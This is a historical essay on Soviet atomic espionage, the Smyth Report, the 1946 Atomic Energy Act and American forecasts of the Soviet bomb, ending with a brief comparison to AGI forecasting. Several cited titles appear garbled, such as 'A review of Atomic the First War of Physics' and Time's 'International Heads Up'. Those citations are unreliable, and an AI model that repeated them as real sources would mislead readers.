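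In August 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, and the KGB lost contact with him for six months. When his courier met him again on February 21, 1945, he was working on implosion and handed over notes. On April 10 Moscow called the material "of great value" in a Venona cable quoted by Dombey (2010) in *A review of Atomic the First War of Physics*, mentioning the explosive method of setting off the bomb and the electromagnetic method of enrichment. In June Fuchs gave the courier a large batch of papers and said the test would take place around July 10. Vassiliev's summary of that meeting is garbled and seems to use one initial for both the test site and the bomb, but he writes that the papers included the actual design. Fuchs delivered more on September 19. Ord dates the "very detailed" information on implosion to October 1945, which fits when the September papers would have reached Moscow. He does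 not mention the June delivery.

Theodore Hall's contribution is harder to assess because accounts of his first disclosure differ. Ord writes that Hall gave a detailed description of the implosion bomb in October 1944, but the journalist who met him that month recorded "a kind of cannon within a bomb", which sounds more like the gun design. Hall told the journalist that his division did not work on the bomb's structure but that he could find out more. He also left a written report, which may have contained more than the journalist understood, but Vassiliev did not copy it. Hall sent further material in the spring of 1945, which the KGB found very valuable on the whole. OSTI describes what he passed on about implosion as less detailed than Fuchs's papers, though useful for confirming them. It dates his first contact to November 1944, when New York cabled Moscow about him, but the meetings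 took place between October 22 and 26.

**David Greenglass** was an army machinist, posted to Los Alamos by chance, who made parts for the implosion work. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran a network of engineers for the KGB. Greenglass knew the shapes of the explosive charges and how the laboratory cast them, but he understood little of the theory. Ord dates his main contribution to September 1945, and the KGB recorded a delivery on the 20th. None of the three men knew about the others. Haynes thinks they suited Moscow perfectly, because it could check the reports of a senior scientist, a junior scientist and a machinist against one another.

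**George Koval** was an American whose family had emigrated to the Soviet Union, where the GRU trained him before sending him back as an industrial spy. The US Army then drafted him, gave him engineering training and, by luck, assigned him to radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later at a site in Ohio. Ord says he passed on details of the initiator, a small component at the centre of the bomb, probably in 1945. Haynes warns that much of what has come out about Koval may be unreliable.

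**Alan Nunn May**, a British physicist, worked on the reactor project in Canada and visited the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory several times in 1944. He gave the GRU a report in early 1945 and two samples later. Ord describes one as purified uranium-235, but Dombey says it was about a milligram of only slightly enriched uranium oxide. The other was a tenth of a milligram of uranium-233, an isotope that can also sustain a chain reaction. Dombey thinks the samples were useful but not of major importance, and cites the official British history's finding that May had no contact with weapon information. A British court sentenced May to ten years in prison, compared with fourteen for Fuchs.

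**Oscar Seborer** was unknown to the public until 2019, when Klehr and Haynes described in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* what they had found in declassified FBI files. In the 1950s, an American lawyer who had worked for the Soviet trade agency told a friend, who was an FBI informant, that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". Seborer had already left for the Soviet bloc by the time the FBI heard this.

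Seborer was an army technician who reached Los Alamos in December 1944 and worked on the electrical circuit that fired the bomb's explosives. The *New York Times* suggested in January 2020 that he probably knew more than the other three Los Alamos spies. Carr rejects this, arguing that Seborer would have known almost nothing about producing plutonium or enriching uranium, and probably not much about the explosives themselves. Carr rates his access as roughly equal in value to Greenglass's. No evidence has appeared of what Seborer passed on, so the lawyer's mention of a "formula" is weak evidence.

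### Perseus

Memoirs that KGB officers published in the early 1990s led to years of talk about another spy at Los Alamos, a physicist called "Perseus". Klehr and Haynes write that "There was no Perseus", and argue that Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not yet been exposed.

Part of the confusion concerns a real agent whose code name changed from "Fogel" to "Pers" or "Persian". OSTI calls him Perseus, describes him as unidentified and says he turned down a job at Los Alamos. Historians later used Vassiliev's notes to identify him as Russell McNutt, a civil engineer in New York who worked for Kellex, the firm designing the gaseous diffusion plant. The job he turned down was at Oak Ridge, not Los Alamos.

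Ord still lists Perseus among the spies, as an unknown physicist who passed on 237 summaries of American research papers in the spring of 1943. The summaries may well be genuine, but they need not have come from a spy at Los Alamos, which was only just opening then. Broda was already reading American reports in Cambridge and could have supplied at least some of them. In 2015 Wellerstein left open whether Perseus was a hoax, a mistranslation or a real person. Carr reported in 2020 that more and more scholars thought he had never existed.

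There is strong evidence that Perseus never existed, but there may have been other spies whom nobody has identified. Several code names in the Venona cables are still unidentified. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret project papers at the Soviet consulate in New York and walked out. The KGB reprimanded its officers for letting him go, and never learned who he was.

### How long each secret held

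Soviet agents obtained thousands of pages of documents. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, noted in 1944 that the latest documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages, and another Soviet source later put the total at 10,000. In a plan from the autumn of 1945, the KGB wrote that up to 3,000 pages of its material at Kurchatov's laboratory had "barely been used". Its officers were asking for more staff and more attention from the scientists, so they may have exaggerated the neglect. In any case, the date a document reached Moscow is only the earliest date it could have helped anyone there.

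Ord estimates that key ideas leaked roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. The table compares his dates with the Soviet records and the earlier history of each discovery.

| Secret | American or British result | When Moscow had it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium bomb is feasible (MAUD report) | July 1941 | September to December 1941 | 2 to 5 months |
| Plutonium can fuel a bomb | Early 1941 | By March 1943 | About 2 years |
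| A reactor can run on natural uranium | Calculated February 1940, demonstrated December 1942 | By March 1943 | 3 years from the calculation, 3 months from the demonstration |
| Implosion is the way to use plutonium | Adopted in summer 1944 | February to April 1945 | 6 to 8 months |
| Design of the implosion bomb | Tested July 1945 | June 1945 | None |

Ord's range holds up fairly well, but both ends need adjusting. At the lower end, if Vassiliev's summary of the June meeting is right, Fuchs handed over the bomb's design about a month before the Americans knew it worked. The upper end depends on where one starts counting. Szilard's withheld calculations stayed secret for three years, and the first working reactor for about three months. The lag for implosion would also be longer if counted from the first suggestion of it instead of from the reorganisation of Los Alamos.

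Ord tentatively names Fuchs as the source for both the plutonium route and the natural uranium reactor in March 1943, but Broda seems more likely. Fuchs was then in Britain, where his known work was on separating isotopes. Broda worked in a reactor group, and his report on British and American progress had left London two months earlier. Vassiliev's notes do not include the report's contents, so this is a guess.

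The lags are longest for basic facts that physicists had worked out by 1941 and shortest for the finished design, although basic facts are easier to rediscover than designs. Between 1941 and 1945, secrets leaked faster even as American security became much tighter. One reason is that the Soviet Union had few well-placed agents in 1941 and several by 1945.

The agents were less good at reporting current events. On August 7, 1945, the day after Hiroshima, Moscow was still asking its New York officers whether they had heard anything about a test planned for July 10, which had taken place on July 16. Soviet intelligence learned the details of the Hiroshima explosion from an American general's press conference.

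### What the spies did not supply

Information about the factories came in pieces. McNutt passed on a drawing of one section of the diffusion plant in February 1944, two layout plans that June, and a few blueprints the following May. According to Dombey, he worked on the plant's water coolers. He would not move to Oak Ridge because he had a family, a comfortable flat and $20,000 invested in a summer hotel. In February 1945 Moscow told New York to appeal to his sense of duty and offer him extra pay. It said it had no agents at Oak Ridge, although it had sent one there in December and could not make contact with him. The GRU also had an agent there, Koval, but seems not to have mentioned him.

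Soviet agents obtained even less from the plutonium plant at Hanford. The KGB admitted in the autumn of 1945 that it had done no atomic intelligence work in the western United States since the start of 1944, and it put Hanford on a list of future targets. OSTI mentions a physicist code-named "Mar" who moved to Hanford in October 1943, but does not say whether he sent anything from there.

Fuchs partly filled the gap. He had developed the theory of the control system for the diffusion plant, and Carr considers him almost unique among senior researchers in knowing both weapon design and the production of fissile material. Together with Broda's reactor reports, his information gave Moscow much of the science of production on paper. But in March 1945 the New York officers listed five sources, said these could not provide everything the Soviet Union needed, and hoped to at least match the quantity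 and quality of their intelligence on aircraft and radar.

Nunn May's samples together weighed about a milligram, while the Hiroshima bomb contained tens of kilograms of enriched uranium. The production plants, and most of the tacit knowledge of running them, stayed in America. Oppenheimer made a similar point at a breakfast in Washington in September 1945. According to the report that reached the KGB, he said that to give another country the secret, the United States would have to help build the plants and special equipment and send its experts, as well as hand over a formula. Wellerstein notes that the Soviet project had some stolen information on producing fissile material, but had to work out most of the production process for itself.

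## 1945 to 1946: what to publish and what to classify after Hiroshima

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed what many of the project's scientists considered the only real secret, that a bomb would work. In the Franck Report of June 1945, scientists at the Chicago laboratory had already warned that nuclear bombs "cannot possibly remain a 'secret weapon'" for more than a few years (quoted in *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy*, 2008). After Hiroshima, Time's *International Heads Up* quoted American scientists who thought that any country with technically trained people could now repeat the American work step by step.

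### What certainty is worth

Part of the argument is that a government is more likely to pay for a bomb project if it knows the project will succeed. Suppose a government values a bomb at $6 billion and expects the project to cost $2 billion. If it puts the chance of success at 20%, the expected return is $1.2 billion, or 60 cents per dollar spent, and the finance ministry will probably refuse. If success is certain, the expected return rises fivefold to $6 billion, or $3 per dollar spent, even though nothing else has changed.

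More generally, each dollar returns *pV/C* on average, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of a bomb to the government and *C* the cost. With a 20% chance of success, a $2 billion project makes sense only for a government that values the bomb at more than $10 billion. If success is certain, the bomb only has to be worth $2 billion. Hiroshima would therefore have changed the decision of any government that valued the bomb at between $2 billion and $10 billion. A government that feared for its survival might have paid for the project even without Hiroshima.

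Before 1945, governments also had a poor idea of what a bomb would cost. The British MAUD committee estimated in 1941 that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, and Ord calculates that the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. In August 1945 the American government put the cost of the whole project at about $2 billion. After that, a rival knew that a bomb worked and roughly what the first ones had cost.

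The example exaggerates the effect somewhat. American success did not guarantee success for a country with less uranium or weaker industry, and a government can start with cheap research and stop if the results are bad. But a government had to pay for the factories before it could test a bomb, and knowing that a bomb could work made that decision much easier.

Ord cites the Soviet Union's expansion of its programme immediately after Hiroshima as evidence of the value of knowing for certain that a bomb was possible. Moscow had received the bomb's design two months earlier, so stolen documents had apparently not been enough to persuade Soviet leaders to commit fully. But Hiroshima also showed what the weapon could do to a city, and the end of the war freed people and money for other work. Both would have led to a larger programme even if Soviet leaders had never doubted that a bomb was possible.

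### The Smyth Report

Six days after Hiroshima, the US government published an account of how it had made the bomb. Officials had been planning to publish something since early 1944. They expected intense public curiosity and, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, thought releasing some information would make the rest easier to protect. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's senior science administrators, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that a free country could not keep the secret for long. Niels Bohr wanted full publicity and international cooperation, but Gosling writes that Roosevelt and Churchill rejected this the same month.

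Groves assigned the account to Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist and consultant to the project. As Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, Smyth first intended to write the whole history without regard to secrecy and cut it afterwards. In April 1945 Oppenheimer sent him detailed corrections to the chapter on Los Alamos, almost all of them to material that Smyth then had to remove.

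Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worked from a written test. Information had to help readers understand the project, or be useful to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out once they knew that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs.
- Fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

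Under the last condition, a fact that a small group could rediscover in a year was not worth hiding, because secrecy would gain too little time.

Under these rules Smyth could keep most of the nuclear physics and a general account of enrichment, reactors and plutonium, but he had to leave out implosion entirely. Groves also wanted the metallurgy and much of the chemistry removed, because ordinary scientists did not have the materials to repeat that work. Wellerstein finds that the report has two paragraphs on Hanford, which took a fifth of the project's resources, and that the Los Alamos chapter hardly goes beyond April 1943. For years, chemists and metallurgists wrote Smyth angry letters about being left out.

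Smyth and Groves wanted publication for almost opposite reasons. Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens could not make wise policy decisions unless they were informed. Groves worried that thousands of employees were about to go home and talk. A published account would show them exactly what they could discuss, and his foreword warned that anyone who disclosed more would face penalties under the Espionage Act. He also asked for more names in the text, since scientists who felt overlooked might reveal secrets while claiming credit. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, was alarmed by the report, but Groves and Conant persuaded him that publishing it would help protect the essential facts. Truman approved the release on August 9, and the newspapers had it on August 12.

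Groves worried much more about technical details than about the general picture, such as which methods of producing fissile material had worked. He thought people would soon learn the general picture from the newspapers anyway. Critics replied that this was the useful part, because a country that knew which methods worked would find the details along the way. Szilard, who had done more than anyone to start atomic secrecy, also attacked the report that autumn, though Wellerstein thinks he mainly wanted a way to criticise Groves.

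The critics were probably right that the report helped countries that had no spies. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who later worked on the French bomb, called it invaluable to any country starting out, because it showed which approaches could succeed. Yet he thought publication was wise on balance, since complete silence would have led to leaks.

### Soviet readers

The Soviet translation of the report was typeset by mid-November 1945, and a railway publishing house printed about 30,000 copies in January 1946. Ord thinks the Soviet project learned little new from it and used it mainly to confirm spy reports, which were sometimes unreliable. It was probably also useful because managers could hand it to engineers who would never have been allowed to see stolen papers. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn wrote that he had a copy for two nights in a prison camp and later lectured on it to his cellmates in another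 prison.

The censors drew attention to one secret by trying to remove it. In the August printing, Smyth mentioned that unforeseen poisoning "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles", as reactors were then called. Poisoning happens when some of the atoms left over from fission absorb neutrons, which can slow or stop a reactor. Groves had considered this a borderline secret. Someone evidently had second thoughts, because the sentence was missing from Princeton University Press's September edition.

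In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared these versions with the Russian one. The translators had mainly used the Princeton edition, but their text included the missing sentence, word for word. Ord concludes that the cut alerted Soviet readers to the importance of poisoning. Kramish's comparison is good evidence that someone in Moscow had carefully checked the two editions against each other. It is less clear whether Soviet reactor engineers benefited. The censors had not been thorough, since the sentence also appeared in the British edition of 1945 and in an American government reprint of 1947.

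### The case against secrecy, and Groves's reply

In the autumn of 1945 Congress began to consider a permanent law on atomic energy. Scientists who wanted openness argued that any country could study nature for itself, and that secrecy slowed down the side that practised it.

Szilard gave senators an example that December. He said Americans should have realised in the autumn of 1940 that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, but compartmentalisation had kept them from putting the facts together. British scientists, who worked without such rules, reached that conclusion and told Washington in mid-1941. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (2002) quotes this testimony and partly supports it. Lyman Briggs, the head of the uranium committee, did not circulate an early draft of the MAUD report, and Gregory Breit was secretive about research on fast neutrons. Quist thinks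 the two men probably delayed the American bomb significantly.

Szilard went further, saying that without this mistake the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. His own dates do not support that, because they imply a delay of less than a year. A bomb ready a year before July 1945 would still have come after the landings of June 1944.

His other example was thermal diffusion, an enrichment method the Navy had developed. The Manhattan Project adopted it only in 1944, and Szilard said it did so because at least two scientists broke the rules and told colleagues about it. An army representative had told senators that the resulting plant shortened the war by a week. But Quist notes that Groves had known about the Navy's pilot plant since December 1942, so poor judgment may have caused as much of the delay as secrecy did. Groves thought compartmentalisation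 saved time. He said in 1954 that the leading scientists would have been "frittering from one thing to another" if he had shown them the whole project.

Groves's main reply to the scientists was that industrial know-how took years to rebuild. On November 28, 1945, at a hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked him how long he would need to make a bomb if he had to start again with his experience and knowledge but no plants. Groves said it would probably take two years, compared with almost three the first time, provided he had the same authority. He thought it might take five to ten years if people kept interfering with suggestions for better processes.

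By this estimate, everything the project had learned would save about a year. The other two years would go mostly on building and running plants, which would be slow however much the builders knew. That supports Groves's view that industry was the main obstacle, but it also limits what he could hope to gain by keeping documents secret. However, he was assuming that the builders would have American industry and experienced staff. A rival with only the documents would save less time because it would lack the staff's tacit knowledge. But if it was likely to make more mistakes than the Americans, it could also save more time by avoiding them.

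In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a declassification policy. Tolman's committee, which included Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, doubted that hiding scientific information could help national security for long. It sorted the project's work into topics to release immediately, topics whose release would serve the country's welfare and long-term security, and topics to keep secret. By the end of 1946 reviewers had declassified about 500 documents, which many outside scientists thought insignificant.

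### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The first bill before Congress, from the War Department, would have given the military considerable power over atomic energy. It failed after scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge led a campaign against it. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced another bill, which would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information", but legislators found it hard to separate the two. Then, in early 1946, they learned of Soviet atomic espionage in Canada and the United States.

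The law that took effect on August 1, 1946, put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which pleased the scientists. It also controlled nearly all information on the subject. Quist considers these controls stricter than any that Congress has imposed before or since.

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress created a category of information called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power, except data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. Restricted Data was secret from the moment it existed until an official released it, whereas information is normally secret only once an official classifies it. Mark and Scher suggest this as a precedent for classifying AI research, though they expect American courts to presume such a restriction on publishing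 unconstitutional.

The penalties depended on what the offender had intended:

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Disclosing or acquiring Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it; otherwise 20 years and a $20,000 fine |
| Doing so with intent to help a foreign nation | 20 years and a $20,000 fine |
| Disclosing it with reason to believe that someone would use it for either purpose | 10 years and a $10,000 fine |

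A spy like Theodore Hall, whose stated aim was to help the Soviet Union, might therefore have escaped the death penalty under this law.

Congress also ended the partnership with Britain. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had signed a memorandum at Hyde Park, New York, pledging to continue working together on some areas of atomic research. The Act banned exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The rules on Restricted Data made it a crime to give a foreign government data on weapons. The safeguards were never established because the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control. The ban cut Britain off from later American work, but British scientists, including Klaus Fuchs, took home what they had learned at Los Alamos, and Britain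 went on to build its own bomb.

### What was left to protect

Congress did not know about Fuchs, Hall or David Greenglass when it passed the Act, and no law could take back what they had given the Soviet Union. The Act required the FBI to investigate everyone with access to Restricted Data, but people the army had already cleared could keep their access in the meantime, so a wartime spy still in the programme would not have lost access immediately.

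Soviet agents had learned little about how Hanford and Oak Ridge worked from day to day, and the Atomic Energy Commission could still hide production rates and the size of the stockpile. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could also keep implosion and the chemistry of plutonium from countries such as France and Sweden, which had the *Smyth Report* but, as far as anyone knows, no agents at Los Alamos. The Act applied automatically to whatever American scientists discovered next, including better fission bombs and a workable design for the hydrogen bomb.

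## 1944 to 1949: how long the monopoly was expected to last

How much the new law could protect depended on how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb anyway. American forecasts ranged from two years to twenty, and some people thought it would never happen. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon* collects many of these forecasts, and Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013) adds others from wartime files. The table counts each forecast from the date it was made and compares the predicted date with the Soviet test of August 29, 1949.

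| Date | Forecaster | Access to American secrets | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Very high, as senior administrators | 3 or 4 years | 1 to 2 years too early |
| June 1945 | Franck Report | Partial, from the Chicago laboratory | 3 or 4 years | 2 to 14 months too early |
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | Complete | 5 years with a major effort, 7 to 10 at a peacetime pace | 1 to 6 years too late |
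| October 1945 | Groves, to the House | Complete | 5 to 20 years | 1 to 16 years too late |
| October 1945 | Szilard | Partial, from the Chicago laboratory | 6 years | 2 years too late |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | Complete | 15 to 20 years | 11 to 16 years too late |
| December 1945 | Senator Vandenberg | Little | Perhaps 2 years | 20 months too early |
| 1946 | Seitz and Bethe | High for Bethe, who led theoretical physics at Los Alamos | 5 years | About 2 years too late |
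| April 1948 | Oppenheimer | High | Not "for a long time to come" | No date given |
| May 1948 | Compton, wartime head of the Chicago laboratory | High | At least 4 years, possibly not before 1970 | 3 to 20 years too late |
| July 1948 | CIA | Some, through analysts from the Manhattan Project | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 10 months too late, or nearly 4 years |
| August 24 and September 20, 1949 | CIA | As above | Probably mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years too late |

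Gordin writes that even the better guesses were too long, which was true by 1948, but several early ones were too short. The chemist Harrison Brown, who had worked on plutonium for the Manhattan Project, warned in early 1946 that America might not be alone "in another three years", which was too short by only months. Irving Langmuir had also said three years, in November 1945.

Bush's estimate of how long the monopoly would last lengthened along with everyone else's. In a 1944 memorandum, he and Conant noted that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to the summary in the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. That reads more like a warning about the earliest date than a prediction, which fits Burr's account in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005) that the memorandum was meant to rid officials of the idea of a lasting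 monopoly. In a book published in 1949, Bush wrote that the country had "more breathing time than we once thought".

### Why people with more access guessed longer

Gordin finds that people who knew more American secrets tended to expect a longer monopoly and were further from the truth than people who knew less. His main example is Groves, because only Groves could see every part of the Manhattan Project.

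Groves, who had watched the factories go up, told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* in June 1948 that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb in under ten years even with complete American blueprints. He pointed out that one plant at Oak Ridge had needed 12,000 construction drawings. He also knew, as few outsiders did, that America and Britain had bought up nearly all the world's known uranium. He knew more about Soviet espionage than the other forecasters did, but Gordin thinks he left it out of his estimates altogether.

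The testimony of industrial executives supported Groves's long estimate less than he thought. On June 1, 1945, executives whose companies had built the plants told a committee under Stimson how long the Soviet Union would need to copy their work. Walter Carpenter of DuPont said a plant like Hanford would take at least four or five years, if the Soviets already had the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought an electromagnetic enrichment plant would take at least three years with German help. James Rafferty of Union Carbide said a gaseous diffusion plant would take ten years, or at least three if spies supplied the details. Houghton writes that Groves grew more confident of his estimate with each witness. But a country needed only one of these plants to make fissile material, and the three estimates that assumed outside help put the earliest working plant between 1948 and 1950.

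The pattern also has large exceptions. Bush and Conant knew about the whole programme and guessed that the Soviets would need three or four years to build a bomb, and Hans Bethe knew the bomb itself as well as almost anyone. Truman, who had little technical knowledge, was convinced that the Soviets would never build one.

Estimates of how long the monopoly would last probably depended as much on people's interests as on what they knew. Scientists who favoured international control of atomic energy had a reason to predict a short monopoly, and officials who hoped to rely on it had a reason to predict a long one. Gordin describes a similar split between the armed services. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb early, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it late.

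Forecasts also depended on opinions of Soviet society. Groves told senators that the Soviet system might never produce "men with courage enough to go in and make the mistakes" that such a project required. Bush thought a dictatorship was badly suited to pioneering science. Many of the physicists disagreed because they had studied and worked with Soviet colleagues before the war. What they had learned in those open laboratories was more useful for forecasting than much of what Groves kept secret.

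### "Five years"

Gordin also noticed that people often said five years, and kept saying it as time passed. They seldom specified whether the Soviet Union would by then understand how a bomb worked, have a reactor running, have tested a weapon, or have enough weapons to fight a war. These stages could be years apart, so two people who both said five years could have very different expectations of Soviet progress.

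The Franck Report shows how far apart such dates could be. It estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, but eight to ten to equal the United States in weapons development. It also said that other countries might have bombs able to destroy more than ten square miles of a city "within ten years", a line quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). These estimates are compatible, but each gives a very different idea of how much time is left. Bush's "breathing time" in 1949 similarly referred to the years before both sides had large stockpiles, which gives little indication of when a first test would come.

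Groves's three forecasts of autumn 1945 differ because he kept changing the conditions. In September he distinguished a major effort from a normal peacetime one. In October he considered a great power with "no particular ideas" of its own, and in November a Soviet project carried out in complete secrecy. The September figure is itself unclear. Groves allowed three years for the science and, with a major effort, five for the industrial problems. The total would be five years if both were done at the same time, or eight if the industrial work had to wait for the science.

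The date from which forecasts were counted also moved. Someone who said "five years" every August from 1945 to 1949 would have moved the predicted date from 1950 to 1954, and increased the error from one year to five, while appearing consistent. To keep to the first forecast, that person would have had to say four years in 1946 and one year in 1949. Saying five years in 1949 implied that the Soviet project had got no closer to a bomb since Hiroshima.

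### How the CIA arrived at 1953

The CIA's error is easier to follow because its analysts wrote down their reasoning. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) examines the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates, which was supposed to combine what all the intelligence agencies knew. In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and Steury observes that its projections had become more precise but less accurate.

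The analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, with some help from agents, but Soviet security soon made that impossible. They turned to what they thought they could measure, above all uranium. On June 1, 1947, they relied on prewar geological surveys to estimate that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide and reserves of another 2,200 tons of uranium. They had no direct evidence of the deposits that Soviet miners were already working in the Urals.

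The analysts based their timetable on the American project. They assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small pilot reactor in June 1947, which would put it where the United States had been in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from their first reactor to their first test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts gave as "the absolute lower limit".

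The American timetable was a rather good guide, although Steury thinks it was a poor one because it allowed nothing for espionage, German scientists, published information or the certainty that a bomb could work. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, reports in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that they later learned the first Soviet reactor had started on Christmas Day 1946. Adding to that date the time the Americans took from first reactor to first test gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the real Soviet test. Some of this accuracy must be luck, with Soviet advantages and handicaps roughly cancelling out. The analysts' main mistake in setting the lower limit was to date the reactor about six months too late.

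They added the other three and a half years because they expected Western export controls on equipment and a shortage of good ore to make the Soviet project much slower than the American one.

Evidence against a uranium shortage had begun to arrive in December 1946. A chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told Western officers in Berlin that his plant was making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. Manufacturers can use very pure calcium to make uranium metal for reactors. By mid-January other sources had confirmed a Soviet order for 30 tons a month, at a purity that German industry had never needed. American firms made three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. In July 1947 a source inside the plant supplied papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German specialists were producing uranium.

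According to Steury, this much calcium could have been used to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, all the uranium the CIA thought the Soviet Union had would have run out in less than four years.

In their June 1947 report, the analysts wrote that the calcium seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors, but that Soviet ore could not support a project of that size. They wrongly concluded that the project must be going badly. They apparently did not consider that their ore estimate might be too low. Lowenhaupt calls this hubris. Steury suggests that analysts trained as scientists may have been uncomfortable with agents' reports and preferred the geological data, which looked more solid.

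In 1948 British and American officers took the calcium seriously enough to plan to sabotage it, but their agent at the plant would not take the risk. The ore figures still limited the estimates. By mid-1949 enough calcium had been delivered to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate allowed for probably 850 tons and at most 1,320. The analysts compromised by assuming either one large graphite reactor instead of two, or a heavy water reactor.

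The analysts had an earlier opportunity to change the date. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. The analysts raised their estimate of how many bombs the Soviet Union could make but left the most probable date at mid-1953. Leaving the date unchanged is the hardest step to defend, because a uranium shortage had been a main reason for expecting the delay. British intelligence also relied on the shortage but forecast a bomb by January 1951, so the shortage alone does not explain the 1953 date.

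However, the calcium was better evidence of the size of the Soviet programme than of its timing. Lowenhaupt notes that the first Soviet production reactor was smaller than the analysts had assumed. A better clue to the date came in February 1947, when Soviet officials sent Bitterfeld more realistic purity requirements, a few weeks after their first reactor started. The analysts noticed the change but attributed it to a more modest experiment.

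The office also paid little attention to the Soviet atomic programme. It wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and Steury finds that none was devoted to the subject. Berlin and the Italian elections seemed more urgent. Compartmentalisation, which had made things harder for Soviet spies, also hindered the CIA's own analysts. Willard Machle, the agency's head of scientific intelligence, complained in September 1949 that its collectors were keeping useful material from his analysts because of "a fallacious concept of operational security".

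The CIA repeated its forecast of mid-1953 for a Soviet bomb on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test. On September 3, an American weather plane picked up radioactive debris over the Pacific. The CIA issued the same forecast again on September 20, according to Burr's (2009) introduction to the declassified records. That same day, Bush and other experts wrote to the Air Force, agreeing that the evidence came from a Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later.

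In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date in its estimates. Senator McMahon then read out the most probable date, mid-1953. Giving two dates made the forecast hard to fault and hard to use, because a government would have prepared differently for 1950 than for 1953.

### Whether the short forecasts were right for the right reasons

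Gordin argues that Groves identified the true obstacles. The shortage of uranium, the damaged heavy industry and the needs of a poor civilian population slowed the Soviet project most. Groves erred by judging what the Soviet economy could do under normal circumstances. Stalin could take resources from civilians without facing unrest, and he could seize factories in Central and Eastern Europe. In Gordin's view, the physicists' estimate was closer only because physics was the one part of the job that terror could not speed up, not because they had understood the problem better than Groves.

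This is a little unfair to the physicists, who had good reasons to expect a faster project. Bethe and Frederick Seitz considered each country's motives, industry and uranium as well as its scientists. In September 1945, about 300 scientists at Los Alamos argued that a rival who knew the bomb worked could skip much of the slow experimentation.

Groves can perhaps be criticized for predicting a long monopoly. In October 1945 he said that the difference between five years and twenty "would depend entirely on how 'all-out'" a country made its effort. He had already identified the most important factor, and by his own figures a country making the greatest possible effort would have had a bomb in 1950. Yet a month later he told the Senate that it would take fifteen to twenty years. He didn't need to know more about Soviet industry to keep five years in his range. He only had to assume that Stalin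 would want the bomb badly.

None of these forecasters explicitly allowed for espionage. In July 1950, months after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, the CIA still denied that espionage had helped the Soviet project at all. If stolen information saved the project a year or two, then the 1951 date given by Szilard, Seitz and Bethe was about right for the case they had in mind, a Soviet project without spies. By the same reasoning, Harrison Brown's date was nearly perfect partly because the Soviets had help he did not know about.

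### Forecasting when both sides keep secrets

To estimate its lead, the United States needed to know how far the Soviet project had got, how fast it was moving and how much American work it already had. Soviet security hid the project's progress and pace, and the spies had strong reasons to hide what they had stolen. This secrecy made the American lead look longer than it was, because analysts tend to assume that a rival has no reactor if they see none, and that it is starting from scratch if they know of no theft.

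Soviet statements did not correct American expectations about the monopoly. In November 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". When the Soviet Union had a bomb, it said nothing. Gordin explains that boasting early might deter an American attack, while announcing a real test might provoke one before the Soviet Union had a stockpile. American analysts had good reason to discount what Moscow said, but doing so left them relying even more on their own assumptions.

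Gordin sees some of the same problems in forecasts of artificial general intelligence, where companies hold the private information and nobody has settled what would count as success. The Soviet bomb should have been easier to forecast, because there was only one serious rival and the Americans had already built an atomic bomb.

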